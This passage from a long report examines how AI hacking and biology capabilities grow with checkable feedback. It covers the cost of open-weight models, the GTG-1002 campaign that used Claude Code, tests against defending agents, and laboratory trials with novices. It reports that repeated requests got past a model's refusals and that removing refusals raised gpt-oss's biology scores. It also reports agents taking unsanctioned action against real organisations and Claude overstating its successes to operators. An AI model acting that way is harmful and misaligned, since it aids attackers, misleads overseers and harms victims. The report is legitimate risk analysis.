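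The lower price of open-weight models makes up for some of the difference. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro and use a checker to find any that succeeded. The extra attempts would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the point where it usually stalls.

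In AISI's tests, V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so its measurements probably understate that ability slightly. Training like that in Vienna could narrow the lag further on particular tasks.

### What outsiders still lack

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to training a narrow skill. A university group made a small model reliable at one checkable hacking task for about the price of a software subscription. Broad skills are harder to train. OpenAI assumed a budget of at least $1 million and used its own training system, but barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. Xiaomi had thousands of chips and a large supply of tasks, most of which weren't about security.

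An outsider who wants to train a model in more than a narrow skill needs many different problems, reliable checkers for them, and a model that already succeeds some of the time. The outsider also needs expertise. Xiaomi's run broke down several times because of hardware faults and memory problems, and even the small TU Wien run could have produced a worse model if nobody had known when to stop it. More capable open models reduce some of these demands because they start with more skill and can provide successful attempts for smaller models to imitate.

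Specialised training also covers only part of what an attacker has to do. Even if a model can take over a machine from an ordinary account, a person or another model still has to get that account and decide what to do next. An attacker could combine a small specialised model with a larger general one, but the general model might already be able to do the small model's task, as V4 Flash could.

### The same route in biology and persuasion

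In biology, an outsider can copy the part of OpenAI's experiment that used written questions, and can expect the resulting model to answer such questions more readily. Training on laboratory results would require an enormous number of experiments. The TU Wien model made at least 24,000 attempts during reinforcement learning, and a laboratory running 20 week-long experiments at a time would need about 23 years to do as many. Anyone with the equipment, materials and trained staff to try this would already have much of what a novice hopes to get from AI.

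Missing knowledge may also limit what extra training can do in biology. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful abilities depend on combining facts about the world, which practice with a checker doesn't supply. They say training gpt-oss on more biology text might have raised its scores further, although a comparison with a similar model suggested that OpenAI's filtering of such text had made little difference. The container problem at TU Wien was a small example of missing knowledge limiting what training could do.

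In persuasion, 24,000 attempts would require 24,000 conversations with people. At $2 per participant, they would cost $48,000, which is 400 times the cost of the TU Wien training but well within reach of a company or political campaign. The noise in each person's response is a harder problem than the cost. Researchers have trained open-weight Llama models to persuade by using a reward model in place of new participants, but only after collecting responses from thousands of people. An outsider without such data would first have to collect it or find a published dataset.

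## Real intrusions and the parts of an attack that are hard to check

An exploit works or fails, and a program can usually tell which. A real attack also involves decisions that are much harder to mark, and the second prediction is that AI improves more slowly at those. Four stand out:

- Choosing targets: the attacker may not find out for months whether a company was worth the effort.
- Staying undetected: when no alarm sounds, the intruder can't tell whether the defenders have noticed nothing or are quietly watching.
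- Judging stolen data: a document's value depends on what the attacker wants and already knows.
- Acting against defenders who respond: they change the network during the attack, so a move that worked once may fail the next time.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

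Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in the attack. It bases this partly on Claude's speed, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than any person could work. The times in this table come from two examples in Anthropic's report.

| Part of the operation | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Little involvement | Chose them |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 1 to 4 hours of work | 2 to 10 minutes to review and approve |
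| Moving through the network | Tested stolen logins and mapped what they opened | Approved the use of stolen logins |
| Taking data | 2 to 6 hours to extract data and sort it by value | 5 to 20 minutes to review and approve what to take |

People chose the targets themselves, which fits the prediction but doesn't show that Claude would have chosen badly. A spy agency usually has its targets already, and its officers may want to approve risky steps no matter how good the model is.

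The handling of stolen data fits the pattern less well. Anthropic says Claude was most autonomous at this stage, where it picked out proprietary information and ranked it by intelligence value, but gives no figure for how often the ranking was right. Claude could have done this work quickly and badly, and the operators might not have known which valuable files it had missed.

Claude's reports also included false successes, such as stolen logins that turned out not to work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries. The operators had to check every claim, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Better software around the model could catch the bad logins, because a program can test whether a login works, but judging whether a discovery is secret and important requires someone who understands the subject.

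Checking limits how much an attacker gains from automation. If a model does a share s of the work, the same staff can run 1/(1 − s) times as many operations, which is five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%. If staff at 90% also had to spend a tenth of the original effort per operation on checking false claims, they could run only five times as many. Even these figures may be too high, because they assume that every step Claude took saved a person from doing it.

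### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers criticised the report for giving outsiders almost nothing to verify. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the address of a server the attackers used, that other organisations can use to search their own records for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders can't confirm the campaign or test the 80–90% estimate.

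Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape regulation to their own advantage. Anthropic has an interest in the story because it sells AI and recommends using it for defence. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's account is wrong.

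*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers thought the agents of the time could not do what Anthropic described. It also treats the few successes among dozens of targets as further evidence against Anthropic's claims. The low success rate is weak evidence against them, because a model can work alone and still usually fail. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about 17% of its targets, and nobody knows how many a human team would have got into. One intrusion into a government agency might also be worth the cost of the whole campaign.

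Later tests make Anthropic's account more plausible. By April 2026, models could complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network without help. GTG-1002 used older models, but it had people directing the work and relied mainly on standard open-source security tools.

### Tests with active defenders

Most hacking tests can't measure how well AI copes with an active defender. According to *ZERO-APT* (2026), which proposes adding an AI defender, existing AI attackers face targets that neither detect them nor respond.

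*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) put defending agents into simulated networks and had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 attack the networks. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6-machine network | Flags taken, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
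| A separate agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent in control of all machines | 0 | 0 |

The defenders had administrator access and, in the last set-up, secured the small network within three minutes. The attacker had needed 29 minutes to take its first flag when unopposed, so the defender won mainly by closing the weaknesses before the attacker reached them. That result is weak evidence of whether an AI intruder could hide from people already hunting for it. On the larger network, the two full defences also made every server unreachable, and a real company couldn't work that way for long.

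Results were less one-sided on more complex networks built for professional training, where the defenders had a 30-minute head start. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none against a defender. On a corporate network, it took over 45% fewer machines against a defender and progressed a third as fast. When a smaller model defended the corporate network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in AI defence or cyber training.

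None of this shows how fast AI is improving against defenders, because the attacker was always Opus 4.6, the only model that could sustain an attack. A better test of the prediction would run several generations of models against the same defence. The closest evidence comes from Irregular's monitored networks, where Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did at writing Firefox exploits. That fits the prediction, but Irregular used too few challenges to confirm it.

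*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI tested detection on a copy of its own research platform, with the same monitoring as the real one. Agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that the researcher shouldn't see. One model found a five-step route for under £150. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of their aggressive behaviour. Whether an agent is detected may therefore depend as much on the defender's monitoring tools as on the agent's skill.

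The same exercise gives clearer evidence that models struggle to judge importance. When AISI had a model review the platform's source code, it labelled many problems "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many of these were less serious or couldn't be exploited in practice. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time, because staff had to sort the results. GTG-1002's operators also had trouble with overstated findings, and curl's maintainers had trouble with minor bugs reported as vulnerabilities.

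There is less evidence on choosing targets. Defenders sometimes set up decoy systems, called honeypots, to attract and study intruders. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) warns that an attacker may spend much of a limited budget on these decoys. An AI agent could notice signs of deception and move on, which a fixed script can't do. But the agent would also have to judge whether a real system holds anything of value.

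### Live networks can be weak too

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing breached real organisations. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Skills that models show on undefended test networks can therefore work on some live systems. These cases don't show how often those skills would work, because the organisations weren't a representative sample and a count of breaches leaves out failed attempts.

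Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a planned security test on a live university network of 8,000 machines, in which ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating agents, outperformed nine of ten human participants. The result gives some idea of the system's skill relative to people, but a criminal has more reason to avoid attention than an invited tester does.

### AI in recorded attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC provided support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, which include phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

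techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a trade body's summary of the NCSC's annual review, reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This doesn't mean that AI made no difference. An AI agent that steals a password and logs in leaves an incident that looks familiar. GTG-1002, with its standard tools, would probably have looked familiar too.

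The number of attacks is a better sign of rising harm than their novelty. NCSC chief Richard Horne told the agency's 2026 conference that the incident rate had held relatively steady since the previous October, The Record reports. By November, software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

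By late 2026, AI's progress on hacking tests had visibly changed how flaws were discovered, but recorded attacks in the UK had not increased comparably. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC had judged that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more frequent and intense. The agency hasn't abandoned that view, and Horne now warns of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

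The NCSC's totals don't show what share of attacks used AI, and that share is hard to measure. As *Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains, a defender sees the commands and network requests that reach its own system, but not the attacker's machine or model. An AI company can see how its customers use its models, but it can't see attackers who use another company's model or run an open-weight model privately. Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, and no AI company would see that use.

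### Why recorded harm might lag behind test scores

Attackers may be slow to adopt AI, but lack of skill is becoming a less convincing explanation. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused hacking challenges that RAND, a US research organisation, had given to people with AI chatbots. Those people had eight hours and the leading models of August 2025, but almost never solved the harder challenges. In April 2026, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour with simple instructions, at a total cost of less than $20. Attackers may still be slow to adopt AI out of habit, because they fear being caught by an AI company, or because older methods work well enough.

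Poor detection could hide some of the harm. Horne said that organisations had failed to put in place the monitoring they need, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Poor monitoring better explains a lack of reported espionage than a lack of reported extortion, because a criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim.

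Under-reporting explains a low number of reported attacks more easily than a steady number. If victims report one attack in five every year, reports still double when attacks double. The reporting rate would have to fall to one in ten for the number of reports to stay the same.

Timing may matter more, because the NCSC's reporting year ended less than five months after Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview, and open-weight models were still several months behind the best closed ones. Defenders have also used AI to find and fix flaws, so some may have been fixed before attackers could exploit them.

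Another explanation, from the forecast, is that attackers can now break in more easily but still need people for the parts of an attack that are hard to check. If that were the main limit, break-in attempts should rise sharply while serious harm rises less. Exploitation has not visibly increased, which suggests slow adoption or successful repairs instead, although failed and undetected attempts rarely appear in the records.

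## Biology: written tests against a laboratory trial with novices

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, but in biology a person usually has to do the physical work. The forecast was that models would master written problems with answer keys well before they helped people much in the laboratory. Researchers tested both abilities in 2025, using some of the same models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

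In April 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions are about how to fix failed laboratory experiments with viruses, a skill scientists mostly learn through practice. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the experts when both answered the same questions.

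The experts' scores look low partly because of how the test awards marks. As Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain, each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must identify all the true ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with n statements right is

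q^n.

With five statements per question, the typical expert's score of 22.1% corresponds to judging about 74% of statements correctly, and o3's score of 43.8% to about 85%. So o3 was clearly better, but it was not twice as accurate on individual statements.

Many of the questions include images, but these don't seem to be the main reason experts find the test hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a 279-question version and left out the 172 questions that need images. It reports that experts scored 21.1% on the rest.

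Models have kept improving. By May 2026 the latest scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

### AISI's comparisons with PhD-level scientists

AISI's tests show the same pattern with open-ended questions, where the model writes an answer instead of choosing one. In December 2025, AISI reported how far the best models outscored scientists with PhDs or equivalent experience. The model scores in this table are calculated from those relative figures.

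| Test | Experts | Best models | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | about 61% | Early 2024 |
| Troubleshooting biology experiments | 44% | about 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |

Language models mark the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says that checking the quality of such marking is still a significant part of its work. A lenient marker could raise the models' scores, but it would have to be more lenient with models than with people to create a gap this large.

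AISI also asked non-experts to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet. AISI tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring matched what worked. This brings the test closer to laboratory practice, but a novice would still have to carry out the protocol successfully.

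### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the knowledge in AI models. Participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, using either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, also above the experts' 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5%, higher than the 25.3% for novices with AI.

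*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats Zhang and colleagues' claim that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase.

The comparison with experts is less solid than these numbers make it look. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, although each answered many. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call ample time. Models working alone also often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the AI.

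AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect that this removed the AI's advantage. If they are right, much of the AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding and explaining published knowledge. But the result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

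### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in a laboratory. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Together, the tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

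The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but no protocols and no help from staff. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

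The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At each step except the last one in the DNA task, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group.

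AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and get further, though it didn't help more of them finish. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI group's belief that AI was helping declined between the second and eighth weeks.

The laboratory had ways to check participants' work. Instruments counted living cells, and a sequencing service read the assembled DNA and returned results within 24 hours. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but 39 sessions did not leave time for the thousands of failed attempts that an AI agent can make before it writes a working exploit.

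### What nine successes can and cannot rule out

Only nine of the 153 people completed all three core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues estimate that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

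Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17.5%.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

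Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate uses many more successes, but they chose the analysis after the trial, and it depends on assumptions about how much tasks and people vary.

Odds ratios allow a rough comparison between the written and laboratory results. The odds ratios for the laboratory tasks in this table come from the trial's success counts.

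| What novices did | Internet only | With AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets of computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | over 17% | 4.2 (2.6–6.9) |
| Wrote a feasible protocol (AISI) | Not reported | Not reported | 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |
| Grew human cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) |
| Completed all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 (0.2–3.0) |

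In mid-2025, AI probably helped novices more with written work than with laboratory work. But the true gap could be much smaller than the gap between the best estimates, because an odds ratio of about 2.9 falls inside all four intervals. The tasks and participants also differed between studies.

There is little other evidence from laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a task with bacteria. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies of this kind were rare, and either very small or short.

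### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

One explanation for the gap is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written protocols leave out. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks, and their analysis suggests that this lack is only part of the answer (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

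SecureBio and RAND looked closely at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them before starting the laboratory work. They found that only 29 people in the AI group used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 who requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those in the laboratory. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29. Measured against the 56, the success rate was only 21%, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

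If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, bad choices on the computer seem to have prevented many successes in the AI group. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

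This complicates the forecast, because choosing the DNA pieces needs no manual skill and has a definite right answer, so it should have been one of the parts AI mastered early. AISI found a similar weakness in 2025, when models that designed DNA on a computer sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. AI helped more with growing cells, which researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

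Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect. But better answers to the same questions don't prove that more novices would finish the work.

Some SecureBio scientists, including Mak, doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials.

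### AISI's own laboratory findings

AISI is more positive about AI's help with laboratory work. It says that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

These findings don't directly contradict the trial, in which four novices with AI completed all the core tasks. Uplift depends on how many would have succeeded without AI, and AISI's report gives no success rates for either group. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this work.

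Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier AI use and success at growing cells. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so their data don't rule out a link like the one AISI describes. Neither study can show whether heavier use caused success, because more determined people may have both asked the AI more questions and worked harder at the bench.

### Why written biology came first

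Written problems are easier to train a model on than laboratory work. Developers can use answer keys to train it on large numbers of questions, and much of the knowledge those questions require is already in the scientific papers, textbooks and protocols that models learn from in the first stage of training.

The timing suggests that much of the early progress came from learning from text. Models overtook AISI's biology experts on open-ended questions at the start of 2024 and on troubleshooting in the middle of that year. This was before developers widely sold models trained heavily with automatic checkers, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in September 2024. Such training may have contributed more to the later gains, but AI companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology, most of the improvement came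 from removing refusals and using the web better, which also suggests that the knowledge already existed in text.

Laboratory work lacks both a fast checker and plentiful relevant text, so comparing it with written tests can't isolate the effect of lacking a fast checker. A task with a clear answer but little relevant text would be a better test. Choosing DNA pieces is close to such a task, because the model has to work with unfamiliar sequences instead of recalling facts. Models did badly at it in mid-2025 and have reportedly improved since. Training with checkers could explain the improvement, but so could general gains in reasoning.

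Developers are also making more laboratory work checkable. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary work. Answer keys for such data could help train AI to give better advice, but only an experiment, run by a person or an automated laboratory, can show that the advice works.

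### Experts expected too little on paper and too much in the laboratory

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would reach certain milestones. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

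The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

The institute later asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial. They comprised 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

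| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated its help in the laboratory. Both forecasts would have been better if they had considered how easily people can check each task, because they would have expected faster progress on the test and slower progress in the laboratory. Ease of checking would not have given them a date for either. Extrapolating recent scores might have been enough to forecast the test result. AISI had seen a model beat experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, but it didn't publish its first overall account of these trends until December 2025.

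Considering ease of checking would also have done little to correct the virologists' largest error, which was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% of these novices to complete the core tasks, more than four times the actual share.

After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could easily be too low, because the forecasters had already been wrong about the virology test. Parry and colleagues note that written test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

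By November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A repeat of the same size might be inconclusive. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, could make a smaller trial more informative.

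## Laboratory robots as a faster source of feedback for biology

The forecast of slow progress in biology depends on experiments staying slow and scarce, as they were for Active Site's novices. A robotic laboratory can run hundreds of small reactions at once, day and night, and send the measurements straight to a model. OpenAI has tried this kind of feedback on two harmless problems, once with people doing the laboratory work and once with robots.

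### Two searches guided by GPT-5

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 had to improve a routine method for copying DNA in bacteria. In each round it proposed eight to ten variants, and scientists tested them by counting the bacterial colonies that grew. They put the best results into the next prompt but gave the model no scientific guidance.

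By the end, the same amount of DNA gave 79 times as many confirmed copies, but most of that gain came without feedback. Five rounds of proposals and results improved one stage of the method 2.6-fold. The other stage improved 36-fold after a single round, in which GPT-5 proposed 13 changes and the scientists kept the best one.

The second project was much larger. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They aimed to make a standard protein more cheaply, in a mixture without living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots prepared them and measured how much protein each mixture made. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the previous record.

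| Project | Tests per round | Rounds | Time per round | Measurement | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Bio, first stage | 8–10 | 5 | 1–2 days | Bacterial colonies | 2.6-fold |
| Red Queen Bio, second stage | 13 | 1 | 1–2 days | Bacterial colonies | 36-fold |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | 1,656–7,809 | 6 | About a month on average | Cost per gram of protein | 40% lower |

It is also hard to say how much of the Ginkgo result came from the feedback. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also just improved two of the main ingredients. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that Michael Jewett, whose team held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. GPT-5 had suggested one of Jewett's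 key substitutions before it saw his paper, so it wasn't only copying. But Jewett's team had tested only 1,231 mixtures, while Ginkgo tested more than 29,000.

The Ginkgo paper had not gone through peer review by June 2026, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

### About 200 results a day

Ginkgo's robots tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 a day, including some outside the six main rounds. The rate rose to about 250 a day in the last three rounds, which took two months. Red Queen Bio's scientists would have produced four to nine results a day if their rounds had followed one another without a break.

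Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 made about 25,000 checked attempts in each step of its training. This table shows how long each laboratory would need to produce that many results.

| Source of feedback | Results per day | Time for 25,000 results |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Bio | 4–9 | 8–16 years |
| Ginkgo, whole project | about 200 | about 4 months |
| Ginkgo, last three rounds | about 250 | about 100 days |

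A broad training run like Xiaomi's would take much too long at four months per step, but narrow training needs far fewer results. TU Wien's small hacking model was trained on 24,000 attempts. Ginkgo's robots could run that many experiments in about four months, while a laboratory running 20 week-long experiments at a time would need 23 years. For this kind of experiment, at least, the number of results needed no longer rules out training.

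But counting mixtures may overstate how useful the robots are for training. GPT-5 designed one plate at a time, each with up to 78 different mixtures. If a developer gave each plate a single score, Ginkgo would have produced only 580 scored attempts in six months, and 25,000 would take about 22 years. Scoring every mixture separately gives the model more to learn from, but mixtures from the same design have much in common, so they aren't 78 independent attempts.

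Extra robots also can't shorten the experiment itself. If every training step has to wait for its own results, a run of S steps takes at least

S × max(L, N/R),

where L is the length of one experiment in days, N is the number of attempts per step and R is the number of results per day. Ginkgo's reactions usually ran for 20 hours, so L is about 0.83. With 1,000 attempts per step and 200 results a day, 100 steps would take 500 days. Ten times as many robots would cut that to 83 days, and robots beyond that number would make no difference. TU Wien's reinforcement learning took 11.5 hours. Wei lists fast checking and many checks at once as separate conditions, and robots mainly help with the latter.

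Ginkgo's average round took a month even though each reaction took about a day. The robots had thousands of mixtures to get through, and between rounds staff bought ingredients GPT-5 had requested and fixed problems with the process. GPT-5 needed only about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

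AI companies are trying to shorten some of these delays. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of a shared standard that lets AI agents operate laboratory instruments from different makers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run one type of experiment about three times faster. AI can also speed up the interpretation of results. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Opus 5 processed a contract laboratory's raw data on one chemical sample in under 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because the sample was in a queue.

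### Steering a search without training the model

In both OpenAI projects, the measurements guided GPT-5's next proposals but did not change its parameters. Other users of GPT-5 therefore benefit from the 36,000 tests only through what OpenAI and Ginkgo published.

Smith and colleagues write that they generated data at a scale "sufficient to support reinforcement learning", but they describe a search. Other recent projects also do not use laboratory results as a reward. *LabEvolver* (2026) presents an agent that builds up experience from laboratory work and reuses it without training. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Rosalind on common biology workflows, but a model can learn workflows from text and existing data.

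A model trained on Ginkgo's results might not learn much that is useful elsewhere, because all the tests concerned one protein. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six, and a more sensitive one detected nine. TU Wien's model also had difficulty with the one type of problem left out of its training.

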